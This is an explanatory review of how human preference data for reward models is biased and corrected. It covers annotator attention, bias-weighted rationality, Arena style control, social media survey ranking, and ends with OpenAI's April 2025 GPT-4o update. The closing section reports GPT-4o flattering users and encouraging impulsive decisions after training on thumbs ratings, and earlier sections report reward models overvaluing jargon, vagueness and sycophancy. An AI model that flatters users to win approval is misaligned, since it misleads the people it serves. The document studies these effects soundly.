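Response times did no better than random numbers. Within a typical annotator's judgments, they correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with how much the four annotators agreed. The times also included answering further questions and writing justifications, so a simpler task might give better results.

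Asking people how strongly they felt worked better than timing them. It improved on the ordinary fit by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance, but the result slightly favours stated preferences.

Agreement among annotators helped most, letting the reward model match the ordinary fit with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations, so the total number of judgments was nearly three times as high. Disagreement is also as ambiguous as an even split, since annotators may disagree because two responses are equally good or because most of them missed the error in one.

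### Getting people to notice

A more direct correction is to help people see what they would otherwise miss. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what 300 people read as they judged 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's comparisons. The text stayed blurry until a participant moved the mouse over it.

People rarely skipped the beginning of a response but often skipped words near the end, especially in the response they rejected. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one. Some of these were words like "the", which people barely look at anyway. Still, an error in the last paragraph has a good chance of going unnoticed.

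Annotators who agreed had covered about as much of the text as those who disagreed, 58% of the words compared with 57%. Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and went back and forth between the responses more often. This fits the idea that slow judgments are hard ones, but it doesn't show why they were hard.

Annotators can also notice something in a response without minding it. One annotator, judging answers to a question about flavourings for beef patties, lingered on the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and still chose the response containing it.

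de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, but they didn't test this. A developer could go further and have fact-checkers mark false statements before annotators choose. If an even split then moves to 80–20, the original annotators had probably missed the difference. If it stays even, the responses are probably close in value to them.

Marking an error may lead people to give it more weight than it deserves, an effect known as the focusing illusion. To measure how much of the shift in their preferences comes from the marking alone, a comparison group could see equally prominent notes about trivial differences.

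Checking every pair this way would be expensive. Xing advises being especially suspicious of even splits on pairs where safety is at stake, and those pairs are a reasonable place to start. But a dangerous response that looks more appealing could win by a wide margin, so a developer should check some lopsided results too.

Limited attention may affect which medical answers people prefer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers that evaluators preferred for clinical cases tended to be longer and to do worse on safety-critical criteria. The evaluators may have overlooked the risks, or they may have seen them and cared more about something else. Pointing out the risks to only some evaluators could help distinguish these explanations.

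### Setting the rationality of each judgment

A developer can also leave the judgments as they are and change how much each one counts. The multiplier on the score difference, which some researchers call rationality, is usually the same for every judgment. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge and lowers the multiplier when the chosen response seems to reflect a cognitive bias.

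One example is the Linda problem. People read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

If d is the judge's estimate of the probability that a choice reflects a bias, then in the main experiment

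rationality = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − d)))

A choice with d = 0.3 gets a rationality of 0.95, and one with d = 0.5 gets 0.05. Suppose three people choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If everyone has a rationality of 1, the fitted reward is 1.1 points higher for the biased answer. If the three have a rationality of 0.05 and the one has 0.95, it is about 2.5 points higher for the correct answer, even though only one person chose it.

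The main experiment used CogBias, a dataset with about 29,000 usable test cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues simulated biased feedback without annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, trained a language model on the reward, and counted how often the language model gave the correct answer.

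| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model without this training | 42.4% |
| Same rationality for every judgment | about 1.7% |
| Rationality set by the judge | 67.6% |

The drop to 1.7% is unsurprising, because three quarters of the labels favored the wrong answer and fixed rationality weights all labels equally. When biased and correct labels were equally common, the figures were 47.9% with fixed rationality and 82.7% with the judge. Training with the judge had no clear effect on TruthfulQA, the test of factual accuracy.

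The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four where it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the ones that the judge tended to get backwards, so the method needs some known answers.

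A smaller experiment, with 205 questions (21 of them for testing), suggests that "rationality" is a misleading name for what the judge measures. When the judge's estimate reflected only whether a question was likely to cause bias, the trained model got 9.4% right, about the same as with fixed rationality (9.9%). When the estimate reflected only the chosen answer, the model got 54.6% right.

The judge was therefore mostly deciding which answer was better, and the method gave more weight to people who agreed with the judge. In Xing's model, by contrast, attention is a property of the comparison and doesn't depend on what the person chose. The study also had no baseline trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much the preference labels contributed.

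Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism in letting a language model override people's stated preferences. They say they do this only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer.

It is much weaker for most requests to an assistant. A judge might attribute a user's preference for short answers without caveats to overconfidence, when the user is an expert who finds the caveats tedious. It might see the sunk cost fallacy in someone who wants help finishing a dull novel because they are already halfway through, but that person may want to know how it ends. The reward model would then give these preferences less weight, and the users would have no way of knowing or objecting.

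A developer could limit the method to errors that someone can check, such as mistakes in probability or arithmetic. For other judgments, the developer could show annotators an explanation of the suspected bias and let them choose again. Some would change their minds, and those who didn't would have given a better-informed preference than the judge could infer for them.

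## Votes that reward length and formatting, and how they are adjusted

If voters favour long, well-formatted answers, a developer can estimate the size of that advantage across the whole dataset and subtract it, without deciding which individual votes are mistaken. The calculation is fairly easy, but it is harder to know whether the preference is a mistake, because people may have good reasons to like long answers.

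### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives each model on Chatbot Arena a single score, so a model that wins votes by writing at length gets the same credit as one that wins by being right. In August 2024, the research group behind the site introduced a correction called style control, partly because its ranking didn't match people's experience of the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, seemed too high and Anthropic's Claude models too low. For a vote between models A and B, the formula in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) amounts to

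log odds of choosing A's answer = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength. The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold phrases, and the γ terms are their coefficients. The regression estimates the β and γ terms together from the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, as if every answer had the same length and formatting.

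Each z starts as a relative difference:

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

An answer of 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) has a relative length difference of 0.02 from one of 500, while an answer of 40 has a difference of 0.33 from one of 20, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then puts the four differences on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

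| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

If the common scale is standard deviations, as seems likely, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. A model that always writes long answers gets this modest advantage in every vote. As an invented example, suppose that A's answers are typically 1.5 standard deviations longer than B's and that A wins 55% of their votes, a log odds of 0.20. Length adds 1.5 × 0.249 = 0.37 to A's log odds, so A's strength relative to B's is 0.20 − 0.37 = −0.17. With answers of equal length, A would win only 46% of the time according to the formula.

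After the adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, dropped from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting seems to explain more of GPT-4o-mini's drop than length does, because controlling for length alone moved it only to 8th.

The coefficient on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also includes length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists. The coefficient on length could shrink in the same way if the regression also included a measure of how much useful information each answer contains.

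The site, now called Arena, still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. Style control appears to be the default for the text leaderboard. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* makes the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit the default for the search leaderboard, explaining that style has different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena would have had little reason to announce this if the text leaderboard already had the same default, and no later entry ends style control for text.

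In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted to ask users to compare two answers, and it corrected for two more biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The first correction is hard to object to, because an answer's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality. The second is more debatable, since a user could reasonably prefer an answer that continues in the same style.

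### The trouble with loading time

The data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

The leaderboard also controls for the time an answer takes to load. Users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that the regression may leave out the real cause. For example, the slower models may have written better answers, and the control would then lower their scores for it.

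Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found nearly the opposite in Arena votes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less popular than other models with similar benchmark scores, and Caoui attributes this to their slowness. The two analyses used different votes and different measures, so they don't strictly conflict. We would expect both results if people dislike waiting but slow models tend to be more capable. Slowness would then appear to increase a model's popularity in a regression that leaves out capability and to reduce it in one that includes it.

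### Finding the features automatically

Style control adjusts only for features that someone thought to include. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the list to emoji and emotional tone, but voters could be responding to any number of other things. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features in the data. It has three steps:

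1. A program converts each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, only about four of which apply to a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match.
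3. A logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The table shows some of the larger effects.

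| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
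| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The sustainability result shows how a revealed preference can mislead. Three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the environment. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the responses brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. An annotator could say in a survey that the environment matters a great deal and still reject every one of these responses. But a reward model might learn from those rejections to penalise sustainability in general, even when the user asks about it.

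Some preferences also reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in Anthropic's comparisons. Developers often train one reward model on a mix of datasets, and it would then learn some average of the opposing preferences.

The method can also test the reasons people give for their choices. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained theirs in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two responses, compared with 33.3% for features that didn't apply to the pair. People's explanations therefore usually refer to real differences in the text. But the test counts any feature that differs between the responses, whether or not it influenced anyone, so it doesn't show that people identify the differences that decided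 their choice.

### Changing labels and learning personal weights

On Chatbot Arena, the largest effect was the penalty for refusing. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response usually refused a toxic request, the other often produced something unsafe, and people mostly voted for the second. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, with no clear loss on other subjects. When they recalculated the leaderboard with reversed labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

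Changing the labels is a much stronger intervention than style control, which keeps every vote and subtracts an average effect. The voters show no sign of having misjudged what they wanted. They wanted the model to do as they asked, and the developer has decided that it shouldn't. That is a good reason to change the labels, but the new labels reflect the developer's policy and no longer measure users' preferences.

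Formatting is better suited to being left to each user. Annotators in Community Alignment differed more in their preference for lists over paragraphs than in their preference for any other feature. Most liked lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They then learned a personal weight for this one feature from up to 16 of each annotator's conversations, which improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but learning personal weights for all twelve features in PRISM had not improved predictions at all. One weight takes far less data to estimate than twelve, and starting from the group's average limits how much a few unusual choices can change it.

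### Reward models that exaggerate what people like

A reward model can exaggerate voters' tastes even if those tastes are reasonable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on five surface features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness.

In ordinary data these features occur together, since a longer answer may also have more jargon and more lists. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time. For example, one version names three benefits of exercise in a sentence and the other puts the same three in a numbered list. Rewriting can accidentally change other things, such as fixing a clumsy phrase, so GPT-4o then rewrote the altered answer to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions,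 which should share most of the accidental changes.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than 50% of pairs, and the reward models chose the altered answer much more often than people did. Across the pairs, having more of a feature correlated with the models' choices at 0.36 and with people's choices at −0.12.

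The exaggeration probably starts with small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. A slight preference like the one for jargon can easily reflect another quality, such as expertise, but a reward model may learn to favor the jargon itself because it is easier to detect.

The disagreement rates are harder to interpret than they look because participants could call a pair a tie, while a reward model has to favour one answer. The study counted a pair as a vote against the altered answer unless a majority preferred it. So if people see no difference between two answers and the model slightly favours the altered one, this counts as a disagreement, although following the model would do no harm.

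Reward models and people can also favor a trait equally often overall but choose differently on particular pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of those pairs. If people and models each picked the sycophantic answer half the time, independently of each other, their choices would differ on 50%.

### Retraining on counterfactual examples

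To reduce the exaggeration, Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs from existing ones in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original preference. For example, if annotators had preferred a clear explanation of inflation to a confused one, the new pair would label the clear explanation as preferred to a confused one full of jargon. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

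The average gap between how often models and people chose the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and rose for two of the five features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

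With 100 pairs per feature, the last three changes amount to only three to five pairs for a typical reward model. But it makes sense that retraining helped most with vagueness and jargon, which the models had clearly overvalued. Before retraining, the models favoured lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less. Every new pair labels the response with the added feature as the worse one, so retraining makes the models favour that feature less, whether or not they overvalued it. A developer could avoid this by first checking how often people choose the responses with each added feature, then creating new pairs only for features that the model favours more than people do.

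Overall scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. This is reassuring, but RewardBench is a coarse test. The researchers also did not train an assistant with the corrected reward models to see whether its answers improved.

### Is length a bias or a preference?

A reader may vote for the longer of two answers because they wanted the extra information, or because they assumed that a long answer was more likely to be correct. Both reasons produce the same vote, so both add to the estimated effect of length. Subtracting that effect corrects for the mistaken assumption, but it also ignores the real preference for more information.

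With style control, the coefficient on length can't arise merely because better models write more, since the regression gives every model its own strength. The coefficient comes mainly from votes in which the gap in length between two models was larger or smaller than usual for them. But a model may write more than usual because it has more to say. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

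The adjusted ranking is supposed to show which model would win if all answers had the same style. It is accurate only if a model could shorten its answers without losing anything readers value. A model that gives three worked examples could match a rival's length by cutting two of them, but it would then presumably win fewer votes than the adjusted ranking implies.

Caoui takes the opposite view of style, treating votes as evidence of what users benefit from. On this view, better tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of what users gained from newer models between 2024 and 2025 when they wanted practical guidance, but a much smaller share in coding. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical advice, while complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in practical guidance. Sensible readers would be expected to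 show these differences, since a recipe, for example, is easier to follow as a list. But the differences don't prove that the preferences are sound, because good formatting might also help a misleading answer most when people want information.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing two longer versions of a short answer, equal in length, one with useful detail and one with padding. If people prefer only the detailed version to the short answer, they want the information, and developers should not adjust for that part of the effect. If they like both longer versions equally, they are responding to length itself or to the impression it makes. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting for a similar reason.

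The rewritten answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues are a partial version of this experiment. People favored lists about as much as the reward models did, even though both versions were meant to contain the same information. This suggests that many readers find lists easier to read, and it would be strange to call that a bias. The results for length are less useful, because the researchers' example of a lengthened answer also adds details and is much harder to read than the original. People who reject such an answer could be objecting to its length or its prose.

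Another approach is to check whether the preferred answer helps readers, for example to solve a similar problem afterwards or spot a false claim. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberately planted flaws. If people pick a long answer with a planted error over a short correct one, then change their minds when someone points out the error, length probably misled them. Their preference for long answers is more likely to be real if it persists when both answers are correct.

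A survey can also help a developer decide whether to subtract the effect of length, even if it is a poor way to set the coefficient. The many requests for longer answers in PRISM, for example, suggest that the preference for length there was probably genuine, at least for responses that short.

The adjustment can also be partial. In the invented example above, length gave model A an advantage of 0.37, and its total lead was 0.20. If half of the length effect is bias, subtracting that half leaves A barely ahead. B overtakes A only if more than about 54% of the effect is bias. Leaderboards can easily show both rankings and let readers choose. A reward model has to use a single adjustment, and full subtraction is hard to defend unless someone has shown that the extra length was worthless to the people who voted for it.

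## User surveys in social media feeds and thumbs ratings in GPT-4o

Social media companies had to decide how far to trust people's behaviour long before AI developers did. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by how likely a user is to click on them, watch them or reply. Some also survey users about particular posts and use the answers in the ranking. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. It withdrew the resulting model within days.

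### From a survey question to a ranked feed

A platform can't ask every user about every post, so it works from a small sample:

1. It picks users and posts at random and asks a question such as "Is this post worth your time?"
2. It trains a model to predict the answer from what it knows about the post, the user and their past behaviour.
3. It uses this model to predict an answer for every post that might appear in a feed, then adds the prediction to the predicted clicks and replies.

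In simple form, the score of a post is

score = w₁ × chance of a click + w₂ × chance of a reply + w₃ × chance of "worth my time"

In an invented example, a click has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

| | Click | Reply | "Worth my time" | Score if w₃ = 0 | Score if w₃ = 2 | Score if w₃ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about a politician | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
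| Guide to fixing a bicycle | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.50 |

The bicycle guide ranks higher only if the survey's weight is above 2.25. Users supply the 0.30 and the 0.70, but the platform can't determine from their answers whether the weight should be 2 or 3.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys like this. The participants had no agreed way to set the weights, even when the goal was only to keep users coming back. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Past data covers more combinations, but the users who saw different posts also differed in other ways.

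The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would get answers averaging only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Weak predictions tend to stay close to the average. If the model in the example predicted 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.30 and 0.70, the survey's weight would have to be above 9 for the guide to rank higher. A platform could therefore give the survey a weight that looks large and still hardly change the feed.

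The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Several participants had found large differences between asking whether people liked a post and asking whether it was good for the world. Others found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding".

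Some platforms tried different survey questions until they found one whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms can use an innocuous question chosen this way to justify a controversial change. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company may have good reasons to show less misinformation, but a survey chosen because it agrees with company policy is poor evidence of what users independently want.

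### Surveys, engagement and retention

Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months.

But a change can have opposite effects in the short and long term. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Tests of new features typically last one or two weeks, and a test that short would have been misleading in both cases.

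The evidence that surveys improve retention is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues say in their summary that surveys can improve it, but they know of no clear public evidence. Several platforms reported privately that predicted answers to at least one survey correlated with long-term retention, while other surveys showed no such correlation. A correlation also wouldn't show that adding the survey to the ranking caused users to stay.

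Surveys have had clearer effects on what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, using predictions of which posts people would dismiss with the small X in the corner raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Clicking the X is behaviour, so the useful distinction may be between behaviour that expresses a judgment and behaviour that only shows a post held someone's attention.

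### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how Twitter's ranking affected what people saw, beyond their own choice of whom to follow. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Many took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 responses.

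Participants described the emotions expressed in each tweet and the emotions they felt when reading it. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and whether it was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, with "yes" counting as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

Milli and colleagues used these last answers to simulate two other feeds. The first took the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from their pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The second did the same but broke ties against tweets hostile to the other political side.

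| Average across participants | Most recent tweets | Twitter's algorithm | Users' answers | Users' answers, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Wanted tweets like this (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

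Twitter's algorithm picked angrier, more partisan and more hostile tweets than the chronological timeline, and its picks left readers feeling worse about the other political side. The difference in anger was 0.47 standard deviations, measured against how much people's chronological timelines differ from one another, but the average tweet in either timeline was well below "slightly" angry.

Over all tweets, the algorithm did very slightly better than the chronological list at giving people what they said they wanted. Engagement was a somewhat worse guide to their wishes only for political tweets, where the average survey answer fell from 0.52 in the chronological list to 0.47 in the algorithm's. That average was still about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so people wanted more of these tweets than they rejected.

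Ranking by users' answers improved most of the measures, though picking the tweets with the best answers guaranteed the rise in the last row. It also made the feed more one-sided. Nearly all of the reduction in partisan and hostile content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents hardly fell, from 34% of political tweets under Twitter's algorithm to 33% when ranked by users' answers. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. On reflection, people may be more willing to stand by their political loyalties than their racial or religious ones.

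Breaking ties against hostile tweets cut that 33% to 17% without reducing how much people wanted the tweets. There were many ties to break because the survey had only three possible answers. Milli and colleagues added this rule because they considered less hostility a good thing, not because users asked for it.

A real platform would probably gain less from ranking by survey answers. The simulated feeds used each person's actual answer about each tweet, whereas a platform would have to rely on predictions that might correlate with the answers at only 0.2. It would also choose from thousands of tweets instead of twenty, which could increase or reduce the gain. For instance, a larger pool might contain more polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

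Milli and colleagues call the answers stated preferences, but participants were judging particular tweets they had just read. The answers are therefore more like PRISM's ratings of responses than its sliders for the importance of factuality. The audit supports asking people to judge examples, but it doesn't show that a feed would improve if users filled in a form about how much they valued civility.

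In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. They found a mismatch, which they attribute to tensions in what people engage with. If they are right, changing the algorithm's weights would address only part of the problem.

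### Why people might keep scrolling when they want to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model in which a platform tries to make users happy but makes them worse off, because it judges their happiness by their behaviour. The paper illustrates this with a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might reasonably refill it, even though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

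The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app and gets an average value v from each post, as long as it is still interested. After each post, it remains interested with probability q. Time on the app also has a cost W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. The impulsive self gets hooked by each post with probability p, and when that happens the user goes on to the next post whatever the other self wants. Averaged over many visits,

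posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the scrolling after they would rather have left. If the benefit would be negative, the forward-looking self doesn't open the app. The table uses invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts seen per visit | Benefit per visit |
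|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only the number of posts seen would count each change up to p = 0.7 as a success, until the user suddenly quit. Studying visits more closely wouldn't prevent this mistake. If more interesting posts had raised q to 0.83 without hooking the user, the visit would also have lasted six posts, but the benefit would have been 3.0 instead of 1.5.

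Hooking people isn't always bad in this model. A funny opening can draw someone into a video they are glad to have watched, so p and v may rise together and the user may gain from both, up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms use surveys to find out when they can trust engagement. If people are happier after longer visits, engagement is probably a good guide. If happiness rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to put down. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the second row of the table, the user would have meant to stay for five posts but stayed for six.

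Surveys can realistically play this modest role, since a few thousand answers can reveal such a pattern even if they are too few to rank individual posts. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making the absence of regret the goal, because someone who never opens the app would also have nothing to regret.

The model assumes that the forward-looking self's wishes are the ones that count. That is easy to accept for crisps but harder to accept given the Twitter audit, where people who had stopped to consider each tweet still chose a feed that kept attacks on their opponents but not those on themselves.

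### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

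OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these rewards affect the result. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

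A new reward can have this effect without altering the old one. Suppose a user wants to resign tonight and live off a candle business that has no customers yet. An answer that raises doubts gets 0.70 from the main reward, and an enthusiastic one gets 0.65. Trained on the main reward alone, the model would move toward raising doubts. Now add a prediction of users' thumbs ratings, which gives the cautious answer 0.70 and the enthusiastic one 0.80. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the enthusiastic answer leads by 1.45 to 1.40. The order changes once the weight on thumbs is above 0.5. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

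Thumbs ratings are still useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, such as a false answer or a request the model misunderstood. But people choose when to rate, so the ratings don't come from a random sample as survey answers do. On Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, the ratings would mostly show which answers delighted people, and many disappointing answers would go unrated.

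### What the tests and testers had indicated

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

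The trial with users was not a fully independent test, because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. The trial could show that people liked the model's answers at the time, but OpenAI needed to know whether the advice was good.

OpenAI was careful to mark which parts of its explanation were uncertain.

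| Claim | How OpenAI presented it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Fact |
| The evaluations and the user trial looked good, and some testers had misgivings | Fact |
| The new version was noticeably more sycophantic | Fact, though without published measurements |
| Several changes that looked good individually may have combined to cause the problem | "Early assessment" |
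| Together, the changes weakened the main reward | Belief |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift | Likely |
| ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Thumbs ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the common claim that they caused it goes further than OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could have established the cause by training the same model without the thumbs reward, keeping the other changes, and comparing the two. Neither post reports such a comparison.

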